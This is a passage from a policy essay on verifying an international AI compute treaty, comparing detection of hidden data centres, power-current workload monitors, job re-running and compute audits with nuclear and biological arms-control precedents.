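| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence, then Iran's own letter |
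| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named the secret nuclear plant at Natanz at a press conference in August 2002. Inspectors first visited in February 2003. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a breach. The inspectors later found other activities that Iran should have reported. A search can produce clear evidence of a violation only if the duty to declare a site begins when construction does.

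Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the site on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about it for some time. Iran had probably learned that they knew. Iran said the project began in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, so Iran may have kept it secret for as long as seven years. During part of that time, Western agencies had information that the inspectors lacked. Inspectors can therefore report no violations when governments already have evidence of one, if those governments have reasons to delay sharing it.

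Satellite images had shown American analysts a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates, but the analysts could not tell what it was for. Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside that showed a reactor under construction, and in September it bombed the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. In 2025 the agency reported finding more uranium particles in samples taken in 2024, 17 years after the bombing, at a place it suspected of being linked to the reactor.

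Routine inspection exposed none of these four sites. People with inside knowledge played a large part in exposing at least two of them, and satellites were decisive only for the radar, which was enormous and pointed the wrong way. Dealings with suppliers can also expose a programme. Libya renounced its secret nuclear programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country.

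Any such list leaves out sites that nobody has found, so the average time hidden is an underestimate. Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear secrets remain. States that want weapons for deterrence or prestige have a motive to announce them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could benefit from a model for years while keeping it secret.

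### Which verification systems missed violations

Baker compares the verification systems for three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop more countries from getting weapons, the American-Russian limits, and the test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind has no known major failure, although weaker, earlier systems did fail. Under the older IAEA safeguards, inspectors missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons-related research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. Governments discovered or abandoned all these programmes before any produced a weapon.

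The clean record of the stronger systems offers limited reassurance, because few states are known to have tested them. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while it had an Additional Protocol in force. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under a protocol, and inspectors found undeclared activities there but could not establish the details. One success is weak evidence of how often a system works, since a system that missed 95% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching the first one. Even if a system caught three violations out of three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% by the same 5% standard.

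The lack of attempts to cheat is some evidence in the system's favour, since states may have held back because they expected to get caught, but they may also not have wanted a bomb. Most countries with an Additional Protocol would probably have complied without it, so we can't tell from their compliance how well the system would work against a state determined to cheat.

Baker is more hopeful, because each strong verification system grew out of a weaker one, usually after a failure had changed what governments would accept. He suggests that states build an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. This approach worked for nuclear weapons partly because Iraq's programme was discovered before it had produced a bomb. It would be riskier for AI if the first failure involved a finished model that its makers could copy.

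### At what size a data centre shows

A data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how far a site can shrink before satellites can no longer distinguish it from other buildings. Their figures are for sites that nobody has tried to hide:

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection by satellite |
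|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, with the whole site in a 12-metre container | Infeasible |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building looks odd. The 10 MW limit is based on one open-source test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

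Because this limit is in megawatts, the amount of computing that falls below it grows as chips become more efficient. In *Google Omaha* (2026), Epoch AI uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that a data centre Google operates openly in Nebraska has 199,000 H100 equivalents and 237 MW to power them. It projects 904,000 H100 equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100 equivalents at today's ratio and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio.

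Small sites matter more if several can work together on one training run. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each site has 5,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 MW, half the power draw at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is few enough to check one by one. A 0.1 MW site looks like any of millions of medium-sized commercial customers, and some of those, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges, also use power steadily. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of such customers would produce 10,000 false alarms per million.

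Epoch AI has combined public records with satellite images to map large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has traced 78% of the chips to the company that owns them. The search covered only large facilities and did not use secret intelligence, so a treaty body could do better. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's caution that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret deals.

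### Random visits to undeclared places

Inspectors could also visit places where nothing looks suspicious. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could host a hidden cluster of 16 chips. If a violator had 130 such clusters, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

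The sampling formula from nuclear safeguards gives about 5,350 inspections for the same problem, so the annual figure implies a search lasting nearly two years or longer. That may be quick enough to catch a long project. But 130 clusters of 16 chips make 2,080 chips. If these were H100s and worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about six days. Chips spread over so many places would probably be much slower, but they could still pass the limit well before the search ended.

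The number of visits is also far more than states have accepted from each other. With 28 inspections a year, the highest quota in the American-Russian treaties, inspectors would have about a 1.5% chance of finding one of the 130 clusters. A government could inspect thousands of buildings in its own country much more easily than a rival could, but the rival would then have to trust the results.

Splitting the hardware into smaller clusters lets the violator use more kinds of building, but it also requires more clusters, which makes a random visit more likely to find one. The paper's result is favourable because this second effect is strong.

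### People who know

A hidden data centre needs people to build and run it. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of telling a verifier, a project with 50 people has about a 40% chance of exposure and one with 300 has about a 95% chance. In practice the chances are linked, because a government can choose people for their loyalty and they may all fear the same punishment, so even a large project might stay secret.

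Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. The three layers have precedents and need little new technology, so states could start with them. But the researchers say it is unclear how effective each one is, since interviews, for example, depend on how well people lie.

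The three layers can also fail for the same reason. A state that can silence its engineers may be equally good at coaching them for interviews and catching foreign spies. Supplier records help because many suppliers are in other countries, beyond the reach of the violator's police.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers using all methods together cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state actively conceals them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. As dangerous work comes to need less compute, they expect searching for hidden sites to become unworkable before chip tracking or monitoring known sites does. They add that if states successfully tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a secret site after that.

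### How large a secret project could be

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios about the future of AI. Its *Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not expect events to follow it.

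A supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, if both countries are competent, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million.

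That median describes what the project would have at the start, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it later. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 1.5 million H100 equivalents would need about 650 MW. That is 65 times the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so the project would have to spread over many sites or be very well hidden. In the story, the secret project has only about 500,000 H100 equivalents.

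The AI Futures Project thinks someone would very likely detect a project of that size even without new technology. It is more confident, and describes itself as very confident, that no secret project exists by 2040 in its scenario, because by then there are better lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its secrets. A verifier today can't count on either technology. Baker and colleagues also mention improved lie detection, and warn that governments could abuse it. The AI Futures Project says that its team had differing intuitions about secret projects and that its estimates remain very uncertain.

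Diversion on this scale is plausible, since smuggling on a similar scale has already happened without a treaty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power. An agreement would give verifiers far more access than export officials have now, but a government planning to break it would have a year or more to prepare and could use its own chip industry as well as smugglers.

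The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, argues in a companion post that large secret projects would be hard to hide. It expects many overlapping checks, including supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers, to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. It considers the remaining obstacles more political than physical. The post's author guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape detection.

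This guess overlaps with the lower part of the AI Futures Project's range, so the two organisations disagree less about how many chips are missing than about how much those chips matter. According to the post, the remaining chips are probably too few to be a major concern. Yet even its most optimistic guess leaves enough chips to break the draft treaty's limit hundreds of times a year, so its optimism depends on the claim that a project of this size could not reach superintelligence before somebody stopped it.

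The institute expects leaders who fear extinction to threaten punishments up to destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a rational state would cheat despite such a threat only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, were less than the chance of escaping multiplied by the gain. At a 70% chance of detection, the gain must exceed 2.3 times the penalty; at 20%, it must exceed only a quarter of the penalty. A leader who thought superintelligence would bring lasting dominance might cheat even at a 70% chance of detection, while one who thought it would kill everyone would see no gain in cheating.

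In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, in a world where governments were frightened enough to dismantle the chip industry. He doubted that either power would even attempt one. Another replied that each country could still gain an advantage by cheating, whatever limit they agreed on. The 70% figure is an untested personal guess.

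If a verifier can't rule out a secret project, it would still help to know what one could achieve. The institute's post discusses letting an international authority find out by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as the secret one might have. The author has mixed feelings about this because the authority would be doing the work the treaty is meant to stop.

Time could help the verifier, because AI chips wear out and a secret project that could not replace them would gradually lose computing power. The commenter who trusted in spies thought that most chips fail after about five years of use. In its post, the institute also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, though it knows of no good estimate of how fast. But Plan A makes AI research public, so the project could run other people's improved algorithms on its remaining chips.

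## Checking that a known site is not doing forbidden work

A state could also do forbidden work in a data centre it has declared. Inspectors then know where to look, and in a closed space it can be easier to show that something is absent than that it is present.

### Why an empty store is easier to check than a real warhead

*Evidence of absence* (Podvig, Snyder and Wan, 2018), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes this argument about nuclear weapons. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and delivers 100 containers. Inspectors have to confirm that each container holds a real warhead, because the state might deliver dummies and keep the weapons. But the measurements that would prove it, such as those of the plutonium's shape and composition, would also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers have worked on instruments that take the measurements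 and display only "yes" or "no". Both sides have to trust such an instrument, and inspectors must also keep track of every container until technicians have taken the warhead apart.

If the state claims instead that a store holds no warheads, inspectors only have to establish that each object in it is something else. They can use intrusive methods, such as directing neutrons at a crate, because they should not encounter a weapon whose design the state has to protect. Experts from rival nuclear states can develop the instruments together without sharing secrets.

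Inspectors can also ignore anything too small to be a warhead. Podvig and colleagues cite a Soviet estimate of about 92 kg for one of the lighter American warheads, and the lightest warheads on Soviet missiles weighed 100 to 130 kg. If a store contains nothing large enough, inspectors may only have to look around inside.

New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, included a procedure for larger objects that their owner said were not nuclear. Inspectors placed a neutron detector near the object and compared its count with a threshold based on B, the average count from natural background radiation:

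threshold = B + 4√B

If the background averages 100 counts, the threshold is 140. The standard deviation is about 10 counts, so the background alone would almost never reach 140. The test works for weapons that contain plutonium, which emits many neutrons, but it would miss a weapon made only with highly enriched uranium. Inspectors who expected such a weapon would need their own neutron or gamma-ray source.

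UNIDIR tested an inspection of this kind on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) reports that inspectors used two types of radiation measurement, supported by satellite images. According to UNIDIR (2023), inspectors used the measurements to clear an empty container and found an anomaly in one that held depleted uranium. The test showed that the procedure is workable, but one day at a cooperative site can't show how often inspectors would catch a cheating state.

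An inspection that finds no weapons also doesn't show where they went. Podvig and colleagues deliberately do not address that question, and they note that nobody has ever fully and directly verified a removal of nuclear weapons, including the Soviet withdrawal from eastern Europe. The advantage of checking for absence therefore applies only inside the storage site.

A data centre resembles the empty store only while its chips are switched off. Running chips is allowed, and inspectors cannot tell just by looking at the chips whether a job is permitted or forbidden. The evidence that would settle the matter (model weights, code and customers' prompts) is as sensitive to an AI company as a warhead design is to a government.

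### Making the chips unable to train

Arms control has often dealt with dual-use equipment by disabling its prohibited function. The United States converted its B-1B bombers to non-nuclear use by 2011. Technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for cruise missiles and removed the cable connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. In 2009 Ukrainian officials inspected 17 Russian Su-24 aircraft at a base in Crimea, where Russia had agreed to keep only non-nuclear planes. They checked seals that presumably stopped anyone from installing the arming equipment.

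Most changes of this kind are reversible, and Russia complained about how the United States had converted some of its bombers. Podvig and colleagues answer that a state can combine conversion with other measures, such as removing the weapons from the base. Reversing all of them would take longer and give inspectors more to notice.

The nearest AI equivalent to the empty store is a hall whose chips are switched off. If a meter shows that a hall with 10,000 H100 equivalents is drawing only 100 kilowatts, rather than the 10 megawatts it would need at full load, at most about 100 of the chips can be running. The inspectors need to be sure that no other cable supplies the hall, but they learn nothing about anyone's models.

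But the chips are then useless to their owner. A state might accept that for a stockpile or during a complete halt, but most proposals would let people keep using existing AI systems. Under those proposals, a verifier would want to stop training but not inference.

One way to check is to restrict the connections between chips. In ordinary large-scale training, racks of chips repeatedly send one another updates to the whole model, whereas a rack that answers users' questions sends out mostly text. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, but the same connection could carry thousands of pages of text a second. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore remove the fast network that links the racks.

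Inspectors could check cables and speed limits without reading the data being sent. But a limit this tight would also interfere with lawful services that produce a lot of data, such as video generation. It would probably also need revision, because AI companies have commercial reasons to develop training methods that exchange less data.

### Watching the electric current

If the chips stay on and fully connected, a verifier can measure physical signals that the operator's software does not report and cannot edit. The simplest is total power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a formula for a conservative upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a given power recording.

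The limit on hidden work depends heavily on how precisely the verifier can estimate the power that the declared work needs. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts, and its declared jobs could account for anything from 8 to 10. Up to 2 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 H100 equivalents, might be going to other work. If the verifier can re-run some of the declared jobs and narrow the range to between 9.9 and 10, hidden work can use at most 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100 equivalents.

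The current also varies from moment to moment, in a pattern that depends on the type of work. Researchers have usually tried to exploit this by having a computer learn the difference between permitted and forbidden work from labelled examples. Two studies from 2026 identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. But detection fell to as little as 43% against some disguises that were not among the examples.

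Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a model only on permitted work and used it to flag everything else. This approach suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare every type of job. Any undeclared job is then a breach, just as any missile covered by the INF Treaty's total ban was, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every form of cheating.

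Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the current through a cable, around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran or trained a small language model, or did work unrelated to AI. The permitted activities were sitting idle, reading prompts and generating text.

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its pattern. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scored how unusual each window was. It splits the data at random repeatedly, and a window that differs from the permitted ones tends to be isolated after only a few splits. Kimpson set a score threshold that 5% of a separate batch of permitted windows would exceed. To prevent a single odd window from triggering an alarm, the monitor raised one only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the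 threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in any of five ways. On the test day it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor on recordings with short episodes of training hidden among permitted work. It detected all 188 complete episodes, the shortest lasting about five seconds, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of purely permitted work.

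These results are excellent, with some qualifications. An alarm was already sounding when 47 of the 188 episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. The 99.9% figure comes from recordings Kimpson used while developing the method, although the monitoring results come from a day held back for testing. Nobody tuned the disguises to defeat this detector, but a government probably would. The language model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have. Kimpson also did not test training spread over several chips.

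### When the monitor fails without warning

The method depends on a reference set of recordings that defines permitted work. Kimpson found that a faulty reference can make the method fail in two very different ways.

A gap in the reference is harmless when it makes the monitor raise far too many alarms, because a verifier would notice at once and record the missing work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

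The dangerous error is when the monitor fails to detect training. This can happen if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recordings, because the system then classifies training as normal. Even a small share of training in the reference recordings could be enough to cause this error.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the model and another to set the threshold. When idle time was in the second set but not the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, just as a working monitor would, so Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is no evidence that a monitor works.

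The remedy is to test the monitor with known training. The working version flagged all of it, while the version with the badly set threshold flagged 0.17%. The tests have to include training that looks more like permitted work, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss it. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of permitted windows recorded on other days.

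The same difficulty arises with warheads. Inspectors who compare a sealed object with a reference warhead need to know that the reference warhead is genuine. Likewise, a verifier who compares a chip's current with recordings of permitted work has to establish that the recordings contain only permitted work. To show that no training is taking place now, the verifier must also show that none took place during the recording. This is easier to check, because the recording covers only a few hours, which inspectors can supervise.

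An alarm doesn't prove a violation either. It shows the chip did something unlike the declared work, which might be a forbidden training run, a repair or a harmless program that someone forgot to declare. When the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't itself establish a violation.

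### What one alarm in 8.8 hours would mean for 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them behaved the same way, the verifier would get:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

That is about 270,000 a day, or three every second, from an operator who is doing nothing wrong. No inspectorate could investigate them individually.

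This is a rough extrapolation from a single alarm on a single chip, and a 95% range for the daily total runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million. The mix of work also matters, because the alarm occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of text generation on the test day and saw no alarms in that time. The true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 15 million alarms a day for 100,000 busy chips.

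Getting down to one false alarm a day across a data centre with 100,000 chips would require each chip to average one every 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take around 7.2 million chip-hours of permitted work without an alarm. The data centre could supply that in three days, but somebody would have to make sure that nobody was training a model on the chips during the test.

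A more practical approach is to look for many alarms at once. False alarms in Kimpson's experiment were brief, and even at the top of the 95% range an idle chip was in alarm only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 idle chips would have at most about 100 in alarm at any moment. A forbidden run on 2,000 chips would stand out clearly.

Under this approach, inspectors would stop investigating isolated alarms, so they could miss a run on a few dozen chips. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100 equivalents would need 117 days to reach the limit in their draft treaty, so the verifier would have months to notice a small but persistent excess of alarms. The approach also assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated. A software update could change the current of thousands of chips at once, and the resulting alarms would look much like those from a large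 training run.

### Repeating a random sample of the work

Current measurements can show that a chip is doing something unusual but not which model it is running. A verifier can check the model by having the operator log every job and then rerunning a random sample. If the declared model, given the logged input, produces the logged output, the job was probably what the operator said it was.

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how rivals might check each other's sites without revealing their secrets. Simple devices on the network cables would record all data entering and leaving the servers. The operator would keep the recordings, and the verifier would receive only a hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from the data that reveals nothing useful about it but changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

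The verifier would later name a random selection of hashes. The operator would have to load the matching recordings into an isolated computer on the site, which would re-run the jobs and report only whether they complied. The operator couldn't substitute a recording of permitted work, because its hash would not match.

A state could show that a missile silo is empty in the same way, by committing first and facing a random choice afterwards. Patton and Podvig suggest in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025) that a state could publish a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos, let a public source of random numbers choose some of them, and open those for commercial satellites to photograph. The state would not need a treaty or foreign inspectors.

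Sampling is very efficient when the log is long. If 1% of the logged jobs are forbidden, the chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The same 300 checks are enough whether the log contains a million jobs or a billion. If only 0.1% of the jobs are forbidden, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. Jobs vary enormously in size, so it makes sense to select them in proportion to the computing power they used. Otherwise, one huge forbidden job among millions of tiny lawful ones would have almost no chance of being selected.

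The calculation is valid only if the log is complete, because a forbidden job that was never logged cannot be selected. In a known data centre, the verifier can test completeness by accounting for every chip-hour. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs used 23,500 of them, the other 500 were either idle or spent on unlogged work. The verifier can use the current sensor to check that chips recorded as idle really were idle. If permitted jobs and confirmed idle time fill all 24,000 chip-hours, no time is left for a forbidden run. Accounting for everything in this way may be feasible for one building but is impossible for a whole country, and it does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere.

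Re-running jobs also produces false alarms. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and *A system overview* mentions cosmic rays that flip a bit of memory. The checks deter nobody if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating. The draft therefore calls for tests to measure how often innocent mismatches occur, and for an agreed series of further disclosures until each mismatch is attributed to error or malice, though it leaves the details of that procedure open.

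### Auditing how a company divides its computing power

A less ambitious check measures how much of its computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish this regularly, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log details of its jobs, such as the user, chip type and time, and sort the jobs into categories. An independent auditor would verify the totals. In an example disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

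Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs a verified disclosure of how compute is allocated. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, would fail if the company could break it on chips that nobody effectively monitored. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

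Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has yet built such a system.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean consider capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research at 15%. If the error is 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is still far below the 64% in the example. In the blog version of their proposal (2026), they roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability as AI improves its own successors) by a year. An error of 6 percentage points would weaken the cap but not make it pointless.

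The same error would be too large for enforcing a ban on individual training runs. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 H100s, which could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about five hours.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the categories rather than the measurements. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, since safety work can also make a model more capable. They propose that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not class as capabilities research. If 10% of the compute outside that category was in fact used for capabilities research, 30 descriptions would have a 96% chance of including an example. If the share was 1%, the chance would be 26%. Both figures assume that a reader would recognise a misclassified project from its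 description.

The proposal also relies on law. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California requires from large AI developers, and later into financial reports or a regulation with penalties for false statements. Executives who might be taken to court over a wrong figure have a reason to check it themselves. A government breaking a treaty would not face that risk from its own courts, so a rival would probably want its own people or instruments on the site.

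### How soon these checks could be ready

To verify that chips are switched off, inspectors could use power meters, seals, cameras and guards, all of which are already available. The other methods need more work. *A system overview* aims for equipment that states could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The design is unfinished, and was published partly so that engineers and security experts could point out its mistakes.

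A government with great resources might secretly defeat seals or the security features inside chips, so the draft does not rely on these alone. It assumes that guards, cameras and sensors will watch the equipment all the time and that inspectors will check random samples of it. Even a highly automated system therefore depends partly on people from a rival country having access to the building.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a guess that governments might need around a year to put technical restrictions on training in place. It argues that any one of several such restrictions would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that new algorithms to get round them would take at least another year to develop. Governments could use the two years to build sturdier safeguards into the chips. The second year is much less certain if AI systems are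 doing most of the research on algorithms by then.

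## Activities that leave little to count or see

A register works if there are chips to count, and a satellite search works if there is a building to photograph. But some activities need only small amounts of ordinary equipment, and whether they are prohibited depends on their purpose. Biological weapons are the main example in arms control, and several ways of improving an AI system share these features.

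### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or amounts that a state cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease. It doesn't ban any particular germ. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the anthrax and the equipment are the same in both cases. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

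A material balance doesn't help either, because the material multiplies. Bacteria that divide every half hour double 20 times in ten hours, which turns one milligram into about a kilogram if they have enough food. An inspector who accounted for all but a milligram of a state's anthrax would therefore have ruled out almost nothing, though the same precision with plutonium would rule out a bomb.

The convention had 189 members in 2025, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on chemical and biological weapons talks. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

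### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some did, which made the cover convincing, while others turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

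In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock get anthrax, and some Western scientists accepted the explanation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992.

The 300-person project in the earlier example had about a 95% chance of exposure. Biopreparat had a hundred times as many people, yet it ran for some 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Most of its staff knew only their own part of the work.

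American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw far more production capacity than vaccines would need, and a test chamber with marks that looked like explosion damage. Their hosts said workmen had made the marks by hammering on an ill-fitting door. The visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but they could not prove it.

Visits did not establish innocence either. Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet team in December 1991. He later wrote that he found no sign of an active programme, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying there was one. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to non-military sites. Russian visitors then claimed to see signs of weapons work at a drug company's plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax. The visits stopped in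 1994, and Russia never opened its military biological institutes to the other two countries.

### The rejected protocol and the talks in 2026

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, randomly chosen visits and investigations on request. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against biological attack without catching cheats.

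In September 2001 The New York Times reported that an American defence agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to learn whether anybody would notice. The purchases raised no alarm. The project was defensive, but a foreign inspector could easily have mistaken it for a violation.

In September 2025 Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to Fluegel's Carnegie Endowment commentary, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", the same commentary reports. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* observes that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition.

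The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has not produced a verification system. A working group set up in 2022 is seeking consensus on ways to strengthen the convention, but it missed its chance to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). When the group met again in August 2026, the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of biological materials and technology among the issues that remain deeply contested.

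By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. But much of the argument over verification was about what another working group would discuss, so even agreement on the whole text would not start inspections. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the next session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December 2026. As it opened, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

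### Two variables, and where AI falls on them

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, trace such difficulties to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. If that is hard, inspectors have to look closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors who look closely will also learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed position over time:

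| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of check | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
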